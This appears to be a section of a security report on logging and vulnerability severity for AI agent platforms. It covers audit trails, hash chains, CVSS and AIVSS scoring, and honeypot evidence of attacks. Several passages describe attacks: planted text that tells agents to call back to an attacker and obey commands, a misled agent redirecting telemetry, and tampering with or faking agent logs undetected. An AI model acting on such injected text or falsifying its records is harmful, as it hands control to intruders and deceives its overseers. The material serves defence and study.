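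An intruder with the admin scope can turn the ledger off with immediate effect, so the operator should protect the logging settings as carefully as the approval rules. According to OSV, a misled agent could change where the gateway sent telemetry before OpenClaw restricted its agents' settings tool.

### What AWS and Docker record

AWS logs activity on its cloud in CloudTrail. By default, CloudTrail records calls that create, update, delete or look up a gateway or its targets, the services that supply tools to agents, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types*. Customers can search the past 90 days of this history, and nobody can alter it. Customers who want to keep records longer have to set up separate storage.

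CloudTrail records agents' calls through the gateway only if the customer turns on *data events*. These cost extra, and AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* warns that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of logs. AWS also classifies activity in AgentCore's store of API keys as data events.

By default, an investigator can find out who added a target on AgentCore but not how agents used it, whereas OpenClaw's ledger records that an agent used a tool but not who enabled it.

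Even with data events on, the records are easy to misread. In the samples in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*, the main identity field contains "anonymous" both for a call the gateway refused because of an invalid token and for a successful call. For the successful call, the caller's identity is further down, among the claims from the token. AWS puts the error for a refused call in the response part of the record, so a search of CloudTrail's usual error fields would miss it. The record of the successful call includes the tool's name, but AWS removes the arguments and the result.

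Docker's audit format covers more of the five questions in one place. According to Docker, it has record types for policy changes, server registrations, decisions on individual requests, and action outcomes. A decision record contains the signed-in user, the agent if Docker knows it, the target, and the policy rule that matched. For a refusal, a code shows whether a rule forbade the request, no rule allowed it, or Docker had an expired copy of the policy or could not evaluate it. An operator can use the code to tell a forbidden request from a fault in the policy system.

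One field in a log record can change the meaning of the others. Docker describes one sample record as a request that a rule blocked, and the record's decision is "deny". But its enforcement mode is "audit", which means Docker records decisions without enforcing the policy. An investigator who read only the decision could conclude that Docker stopped a request it may have let through.

When network access needs approval, Docker logs the held request and, if the user approves it, writes a second record with the same ID. It writes no second record if the user dismisses the request. Approvals for MCP requests have no such ID, and Docker includes a hash of the request only if the user declines. An investigator therefore has less proof of which MCP requests a user approved than of which they declined, although the approved requests are the ones that can do harm.

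### Hash chains

An intruder who controls the gateway may also edit its log. A *hash chain* can reveal this. The platform stores a hash with each record, calculated from that record and the hash before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the first record uses a fixed starting value. If an intruder changes "Tom" to "Priya" in record 4182, h(4182) will no longer match the stored hash when an investigator recalculates it. Replacing that one hash does not hide the change, because h(4183) depends on it. Deleting a record from the middle of the log also breaks the chain.

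A chain by itself does not detect three kinds of tampering:

- **A complete rewrite.** The calculation needs no secret, so an intruder can change record 4182 and recalculate every later hash.
- **A missing end.** If the intruder deletes the last 50 records, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid.
- **A false or missing entry.** The chain protects a record only after the platform has written it.

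The first two gaps close if the platform regularly sends its latest hash to a system that the intruder cannot alter. If it does so every ten minutes, an intruder can secretly rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a permission gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and records every decision in a hash chain. Kodathala acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal a rewrite of the whole database. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) mentions a draft internet standard that combines a hash chain with optional digital signatures. Signatures also prevent a rewrite, but only if the intruder cannot use the signing key.

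In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the third gap using records written by a *harness*, the code that carries out a model's tool calls. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

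Gaps also occur without an attacker. SWE-agent, a research tool for writing software, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. When it rejected a reply from the model, for instance because the reply contained several tool calls at once, it saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

### Keeping a second record

Dai and colleagues found the missing calls because their test environment kept a separate record of the traffic between the harness and the model. By comparing this record with the harness's own, they could find entries that the harness had left out or invented. In one set of tests, this method detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Models that read only the harness's record were much less reliable. One detected 49% of the alterations, and another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

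These tests used coding tasks, but the method also applies to changes to a platform's settings. For Tom's change, the company's login service and the approval service can each hold part of the evidence. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, so operators have to arrange for one themselves.

The second copy should be on a system where the gateway can add records but not change or delete them, under an administrator account that neither the gateway nor its agents can use. OpenClaw recommends an external system to anyone who needs a complete archive. OpenClaw can export activity through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, but this is off by default. Exporting the text of ordinary log lines, including those about settings, requires another option, which also exports messages and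 tool content. An operator who wants only the log lines can use a separate program to copy the log file.

A platform also needs a rule for when it cannot write a record. OpenClaw lets the agent continue, which is reasonable for thousands of routine tool calls. Changes to an agent's capabilities are much rarer, so a platform can write the record first and refuse the change if that fails. Under this rule, a full disk would stop the owner from disabling a dangerous tool, so it is sensible to exempt changes that only reduce what an agent can do.

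### Content, privacy and secrets

Zhao notes that a draft standard for agent authorization requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require the arguments that determine its effect. A log might therefore show that an agent sent an email but not who received it, and an investigator may be unable to tell a routine message from a leak.

Logging everything creates a different risk, because the logs can expose sensitive data. OpenClaw stores full transcripts so that sessions can continue, and its *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that they can contain pasted secrets, file contents and command output. Any program with read access to the transcript files can see this material. OpenClaw always masks text that looks like a secret in logs and transcripts, but pattern matching can miss an unusual password and will not detect a private conversation.

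Pseudonyms give limited protection. OpenClaw replaces account and conversation identifiers in its message records with keyed hashes, but it stores the key in the same database, so anyone who can read it can calculate the hash for a particular phone number and check whether it appears.

Capability changes are easier to log in full than conversations, because the old and new values are usually short and rarely personal. If a value is secret, the platform can log that it changed without including it. A system prompt may be too long or sensitive for the main log, so the platform can store its hash there and keep the text in encrypted storage with a shorter retention period. The same method works for tool arguments, but short values such as phone numbers should have a keyed hash. Anyone who sees an ordinary hash of a phone number could recover the number by hashing guesses until one matches.

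Deleting personal data does not have to break a hash chain. Kodathala's system erases the encrypted content but keeps the rows. In general, this works if the chain covers a hash of the content instead of the content itself. An investigator can then confirm that nobody removed a record, but cannot recover the erased content.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.

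The requirement does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the original date for most high-risk obligations as 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect a few days before that, on 27 July, according to Cooley, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
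- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that other EU laws regulate.

Whether the 2027 date applies depends on how a system is used, not on whether it runs on an agent platform. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under that date, while one that manages its owner's reminders would not, even if both ran on the same OpenClaw installation.

Article 12 leaves much of the design open. According to Zhao, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

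## How severe is an unauthenticated path to a control function?

An operator who runs several agent platforms cannot fix every flaw at once and has to decide which advisory to deal with first. Most advisories give a severity score, which describes how bad an attack could be but not how likely it is, so the operator needs other evidence to judge likelihood.

### How CVSS calculates a score

The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, the US non-profit organization that owns it, publishes the formula and divides scores into bands: 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The *base score* describes the flaw itself, apart from any particular installation. In version 3.1, the scorer first answers these questions:

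| Metric | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker cannot control? | No (low) 0.77, yes (high) 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Must another person do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
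| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much of each does the victim lose? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

One more choice, which CVSS calls Scope, records whether the damage spreads to something under separate access control. It has nothing to do with the scopes that OpenClaw attaches to a connection. If the damage does not spread, the formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

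impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

Suppose a stranger can call a control function over the network at will, without an account or anyone's help. Exploitability is then as high as it can be:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

If an unauthenticated attacker can cause a high loss on all three measures, impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and the total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8. If all three losses are low, impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) = 3.37, and the total of 7.26 rounds up to 7.3.

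PraisonAI had one flaw of each kind. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45055* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.8 to CVE-2026-47396, a flaw in the call server, which approved everyone when no token was set. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) gives 7.3 to the flaw in the older server, which had authentication turned off. Both records describe a low-complexity network attack that requires no privileges or user interaction. The 2.5-point gap comes entirely from what the scorers assumed an unauthenticated caller could get the agents to do.

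The difference arises because callers of the older server could only start the owner's workflow, while the call server passed the caller's own message to an agent. The older server's case fits FIRST's definition of a low loss, in which the attacker cannot control what they obtain or change. But Positive Technologies also notes that the impact depends on the agents and the tools connected to them, and Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, makes the same point about the older server. Clark works for Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks.

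FIRST's rules do not settle what scorers should assume about those tools. Under the rules, scorers should assume the reasonable worst case across different installations, which for the older server might be a workflow with a shell. But they should also count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and they cannot be confident that someone else's workflow includes a shell.

The designers of the CVSS formula rated a set of real flaws by hand and then hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the ratings, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). To test the equation, 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS ranked 66 common combinations of values, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. The official scores differed from the closest set of scores consistent with the experts'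 combined ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. A difference of a tenth or two between flaws therefore means little, but the gap between PraisonAI's flaws is too large to be explained by error in the equation. Because the experts were given the values, the study did not test whether two people who examine the same flaw would choose the same ones.

### When scorers disagree

Severity scores for the same flaw often differ. CVE-2026-28472, an OpenClaw flaw, let a client skip the device check by presenting any non-empty token. OSV scores it 9.8, while AISLE, the security company that says it discovered the flaw, scores it 8.1. The scores differ only because OSV rates attack complexity as low and AISLE rates it as high. The high rating reduces the exploitability subscore from 3.89 to 2.22, which moves the flaw out of the critical band.

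Under FIRST's rules, a scorer must assume that any configuration an attack needs is in place. The attack's complexity therefore can't be scored as high just because it worked only on gateways with particular settings. Unless AISLE had some other obstacle in mind, 9.8 follows the rules more closely, though it is the less useful score for an operator whose gateway never had those settings.

The choice of attack vector can also make a severity score hard to interpret. OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026) describes another PraisonAI flaw as unauthenticated remote code execution in its title, but its CVSS vector classifies the attack as local, which gives a score of 8.4. With a network attack vector and the same other values, the score would have been 9.8.

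Severity scores differ most for two OpenClaw flaws, each of which let a client with the gateway's shared secret give itself administrator scopes. CVSS version 4 replaces the Scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. Mondoo, a vulnerability management vendor, gives CVE-2026-22172 a score of 9.4, with every kind of damage rated high. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) gives the other flaw 5.3. It rates damage to integrity as low and lists no other damage, although its text states that attackers could obtain the admin scope.

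Neither record gives reasons for its score, but the scorers probably disagreed about how much access a client with the shared secret already had. CVSS counts only the access an attacker gains through the flaw. OpenClaw treats anyone who holds the secret as a trusted operator, so under its assumptions a client that promotes itself to administrator gains little, and 5.3 is defensible. If a scorer instead treats the scopes as a real boundary, the flaw lets a limited client take over the gateway and everything connected to it, which would justify a higher score.

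Even when scorers agree about a flaw, the version of CVSS they use can change its severity band. PraisonAI's older server scores 7.3 (high) under version 3.1, but Mend.io's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) gives it 6.9 (medium) under version 4. A company that repairs high-severity flaws first would fix this one sooner if its software displayed the version 3.1 score.

### Is a missing check always critical?

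Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* recommends treating "unauthenticated on the internet" as "compromised". This is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix today, but it overstates the severity of exposing some control functions.

The argument for treating an unauthenticated path as severe is strongest where the control function can change settings or install tools, as in Bifrost and Ruflo. A caller can give the agent a shell and then use it, so the damage is limited only by what the platform can grant.

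A function that only starts a run does not let the caller raise the limit. Its severity depends on what the agent already has. CVSS provides for this with an *environmental score*, in which an operator replaces the general assumptions with facts about their own installation. The table does this for the two PraisonAI servers, using invented installations:

| Installation | Values the operator changes | Score |
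|---|---|---|
| Call server on the internet, agent with a shell and company credentials | None | 9.8 |
| The same agent, server on loopback only | Vector to local | 8.4 |
| Call server on the internet, agent that answers from public documents | Confidentiality and integrity to low | 8.6 |
| Older server on the internet, workflow that summarizes public news | None | 7.3 |
| Older server on the internet, workflow that issues refunds | Integrity to high | 8.6 |

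The third agent holds no secrets, but its server still scores 8.6 because a stranger can remove every agent from it, which is a total loss of availability. The score in the last row is higher than the published 7.3. FIRST allows this, and an operator whose workflow can move money should not rely on the published score.

Moving the server to loopback lowers the score by only 1.4 points, even though people who scan the internet for open ports can no longer reach it. The formula adds exploitability to impact, so a flaw with a large impact keeps a high score even if few people could exploit it. An operator who sorts by score alone may fix a loopback service on a laptop before an open server that scores 7.3.

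The base score also does not measure how long the damage lasts. CVSS can give the same high rating for loss of integrity to a single harmful command and to a planted memory entry or scheduled job that remains after the flaw is fixed. Version 4 has a relevant optional metric called Recovery, but it does not change the score, and it is undefined in the record for Langflow's CVE-2026-33017.

A missing authentication check on a function that changes settings or installs code is critical on almost any server that strangers can reach. If the function starts runs, the severity depends on the workflow. If it only returns a health report, the severity is below "high".

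### What AIVSS adds

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has proposed the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to score the features that CVSS leaves out. AIVSS reached version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The scorer starts with a CVSS version 4 score and rates the agent on ten factors. These include whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers things between sessions, whether it can take on other identities, and whether it can change its own configuration. Each factor counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. Then:

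uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed description exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation value runs from 1 for weak protection down to 0.67 for strong protection that the operator has tested.

One of OWASP's examples is an agent that keeps using administrator credentials from an earlier session. The CVSS score is 8.7 and the factors add up to 8, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.01 and the final score is 9.7.

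The effect is larger for a flaw with a lower starting score. The flaw in PraisonAI's older server scores 6.9 under CVSS version 4. AIVSS raises this to 7.5 for a simple workflow with a factor sum of 2, and to 9.3 for a powerful, autonomous workflow with a sum of 8. The same flaw can therefore be high severity on one server and critical on another, which matches what Clark and Positive Technologies say about tools.

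AIVSS also directly scores an agent's lasting memory and its ability to reconfigure itself, which the CVSS base score barely reflects. The ten factors are a useful checklist for describing an agent, even for someone who never calculates the score.

The arithmetic is harder to defend because all the factors have equal weight, so directing the agent in natural language counts as much as its ability to act without approval. AIVSS also counts some of the damage twice. In one OWASP example, CVSS already rates the impact as high because the agent can execute code, and AIVSS then adds a full point for the agent's tools. A flaw that starts at 9.4 can gain at most 0.6, so AIVSS adds little information about flaws that CVSS already rates near the top. The factors can only raise a score, so AIVSS cannot lower a CVSS score that assumed a dangerous agent when the actual agent is harmless.

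OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional, asks organizations to report how well their protections work, and warns against averaging scores or ranking flaws by decimals within a band. When most of a score comes from the uplift, it advises operators to restrict the agent before focusing on the underlying flaw. That advice suits an agent that can be manipulated into misusing a tool, but for a control function with no authentication, requiring a credential is usually quicker and blocks anyone who lacks one.

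### When maintainers say it is not a flaw

Before scoring a finding, someone has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* has a list headed "Not vulnerabilities by design", which describes reports that the developers usually close without action. Among them are:

- Planted text that makes an agent misbehave without getting past an access rule, authentication or the sandbox.
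- Attacks that assume hostile users share one gateway.
- An operator reading other people's sessions on a shared gateway.
- The absence of certain web protections on a gateway that only listens on loopback.
- Automatic approval of a new node after the gateway has confirmed the node's key over SSH.

OpenClaw also says that letting an agent run commands on the host without approval prompts is an intentional default for a single trusted operator.

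The developers have a reasonable case. A platform built to run commands for its owner will always look dangerous if you ignore who is sending them. If every report that overlooked this received a CVE, operators would have more trouble finding the flaws that let unauthorized people in. A published list also lets researchers and buyers see in advance what the developers do and don't promise.

The list does not excuse missing authentication, because its first item applies only if nothing bypasses authentication, an access rule or the sandbox. OpenClaw did issue an advisory when its agents could get around the guard on protected settings. But a documented limit protects only people who know about it. An owner who has never read the trust model may put two customers on one gateway, and the harm to those customers is the same whether or not the developers call it a flaw.

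Ray, Anyscale's open-source software for spreading AI computations over many machines, has a job interface that runs whatever code a caller submits. In 2023, that interface had no authentication. When researchers reported this as CVE-2023-48022, Anyscale disputed it, saying that Ray's documentation told people to use the software only inside a strictly controlled network. The public record of the flaw included that objection.

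In March 2024, the security software vendor Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers for about seven months. Oligo argued that the dispute had made matters worse, because some scanning tools did not alert operators to disputed flaws. Anyscale's instructions had not kept the servers off the internet, though Anyscale was right that the operators had ignored them. A credential check would have worked even for operators who had not read the instructions. Ray's developers later added optional token authentication.

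### Exposed, unauthenticated, probed, compromised

The likelihood of an attack depends first on how many control functions strangers can reach. Published figures on this measure several different things:

| Finding | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | An organization runs the software | Whether outsiders can reach it |
| Exposed | The server answers over the internet | Whether it asks for a credential |
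| Unauthenticated | A function works without a credential | Whether anyone has used it |
| Probed | Someone tested the server | Whether they went further |
| Compromised | An intruder read, changed or ran something | How far the intruder got |

Large percentages in security reports often measure only how widely software is deployed. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes research by Wiz in which at least 57% of organizations had deployed self-hosted agent technology. Wiz also reports that 90% of cloud environments run some kind of self-hosted AI software. Neither figure shows that any server is open.

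Counts of exposed servers come from scanning the internet for machines that respond like a particular product, so they include servers that show only a login page. OpenClaw requires authentication by default, so an exposed gateway will normally refuse a stranger, though a weak password or an unpatched flaw may let them in. Wiz names Flowise, which is used to build agents, among the tools that ship without authentication. If a scan found 10,000 servers of each kind, the Flowise count would be much closer to the number that strangers could control.

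Scans can overcount exposed servers because they may include decoys set up by researchers or count one installation several times if it answers at several addresses. They can also undercount, because they miss servers on unusual ports and can't easily detect weak passwords. For example, Wiz saw attackers try LiteLLM's well-known default master key. A scan would record a server that still accepts this key as protected, although in practice it is as open as one with no authentication.

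### How soon attackers arrive

Sysdig runs decoy servers, known as *honeypots*, and records who contacts them. A honeypot has no ordinary users, so almost any visitor is a scanner or an attacker.

GitHub's advisory database published the flaw in PraisonAI's older server on May 11, 2026, at 13:56 UTC. According to Clark, a scanner that identified itself as a CVE detector requested the list of agents without a credential at 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later. It had made about 70 requests in about 50 seconds while looking for several kinds of AI software, and it never started the workflow. Clark interprets this as a validation step to confirm that a host is open and record it for later use.

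How short the interval was depends on the starting date. According to GCVE, the CVE record became public on May 8 with a link to the project's own advisory, and CISA noted the same day that exploit code existed. Counted from that date, the scanner took a little over three days. By either count, an operator who installs updates once a month would have been too late.

Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 drew more serious attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attempt to run code about 20 hours after the March 17 advisory, when Sysdig knew of no public exploit code. The advisory had described the flaw in enough detail for attackers to write their own exploits. Within 25 hours, an attacker had begun collecting a decoy system's stored credentials.

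Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses in 48 hours, but there may have been far fewer attackers. Four addresses sent identical code and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent their results to the same server.

The way CVSS adjusts scores over time fits these cases poorly. FIRST lets scorers adjust the base score as circumstances change, and the score drops once an official fix exists. If a fix is available and the only public exploit code is proof-of-concept, a 9.8 becomes 9.8 × 0.95 × 0.94, or 8.8 after rounding up. But a server is no safer until someone updates it, and in Langflow's case attackers learned where to look from the advisory that accompanied the fix.

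Two cases cannot establish a typical time to attack. Sysdig sells real-time intrusion detection tools and has little reason to write about an advisory that no attacker acted on. The cases do show that attackers can respond to an advisory within a day, even for software as little known as PraisonAI. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days.

### What attackers did to Wiz's decoys

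In August 2026, Wiz published the results of running decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama and other AI software for 90 days. Its report is more useful for learning what attackers do after they gain access.

Some of them used CVE-2026-59822, a flaw that Wiz had discovered in LiteLLM. LiteLLM's check on a caller's token also failed open. When the check failed, LiteLLM treated the caller as a user without restrictions instead of refusing the request, so any token gave full access to the connected MCP tools. Attackers tried it with tokens one character long.

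Other attackers used LiteLLM's MCP server test function to install a cryptocurrency miner. The command they supplied also returned a valid reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed. Wiz points out that any tool that checks an MCP configuration by running the command it contains has the same weakness if attackers can reach the tool.

A third group sent text to agents built with LangChain, Flowise and similar tools, rather than attacking a control function directly. The text told the agent to contact an address that the attackers watched. If a signal arrived, the attackers knew that the agent had a shell and had obeyed, and they sent more commands. Authentication would keep strangers from sending such messages to a private agent, but it would not protect an agent meant to read text from the public.

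Most of Wiz's examples end in stolen keys or cryptocurrency mining. On LiteLLM, intruders read the master key from the running program's memory because no file contained it. They also asked which model was behind the server before deciding how to exploit it. On Langflow, one intruder hid a miner in a folder named like a coding agent's settings folder. None of the examples involves patient misuse of an agent's settings, which the agent's designers might fear most. That may be because a decoy has no real customers or email worth taking over.

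Wiz's report does not give totals for attacks or attackers, or count the real servers that attackers broke into. Its evidence shows that these attacks happen, but not what share of open servers suffer them. Wiz also sells products for finding and protecting such servers.

Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that decoys run by the research firm GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, which runs language models but is not itself an agent platform. One attacker can produce thousands of sessions, so the figure measures activity against decoys, not how many owners lost control of a server.

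### CISA's list of exploited flaws

Many operators check CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue for evidence of real-world exploitation. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. Scanning for a flaw does not count as exploitation, but an attempt to exploit it can, even if the attempt fails or the target is a decoy. US federal civilian agencies must apply the remedy for each listed flaw by a set date, and other organizations use the catalogue as a guide.

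CISA added the Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on March 25, 2026, eight days after the advisory, and gave agencies until April 8 to address it, according to GCVE. It added the flaw in LiteLLM's test function in June. According to Wiz, outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine the LiteLLM flaw with the bypass in Starlette.

Lists of exploited flaws can disagree, as they did about the flaw in PraisonAI's older server. A KEVIntel entry included in GCVE classed it as exploited on May 14 with 70% confidence, but according to the same entry, CISA had not listed it. Sysdig's scanner had read a list of agents without permission and started nothing, which one organization might call exploitation and another reconnaissance.

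GCVE also shows scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST runs separately from CVSS. EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

| | PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 score | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| First targeted request to Sysdig's decoys | 3 hours 44 minutes after GitHub's advisory | About 20 hours after the advisory |
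| What attackers did there | Listed the agents | Ran code and collected credentials |
| CISA's list | Not listed when KEVIntel made its entry | Added March 25, 2026 |
| Estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days | 0.8% (October 9, 2026) | 96% (November 11, 2026) |

The flaw that was probed sooner has by far the lower estimate, so how soon a flaw is probed is a poor guide to how much exploitation will follow. The estimates cover worldwide activity, not the risk to one server. A PraisonAI server that is open to the internet and runs a workflow with a shell is still an easy target for anyone who finds it, and its owner has no reason to wait for CISA before securing it.
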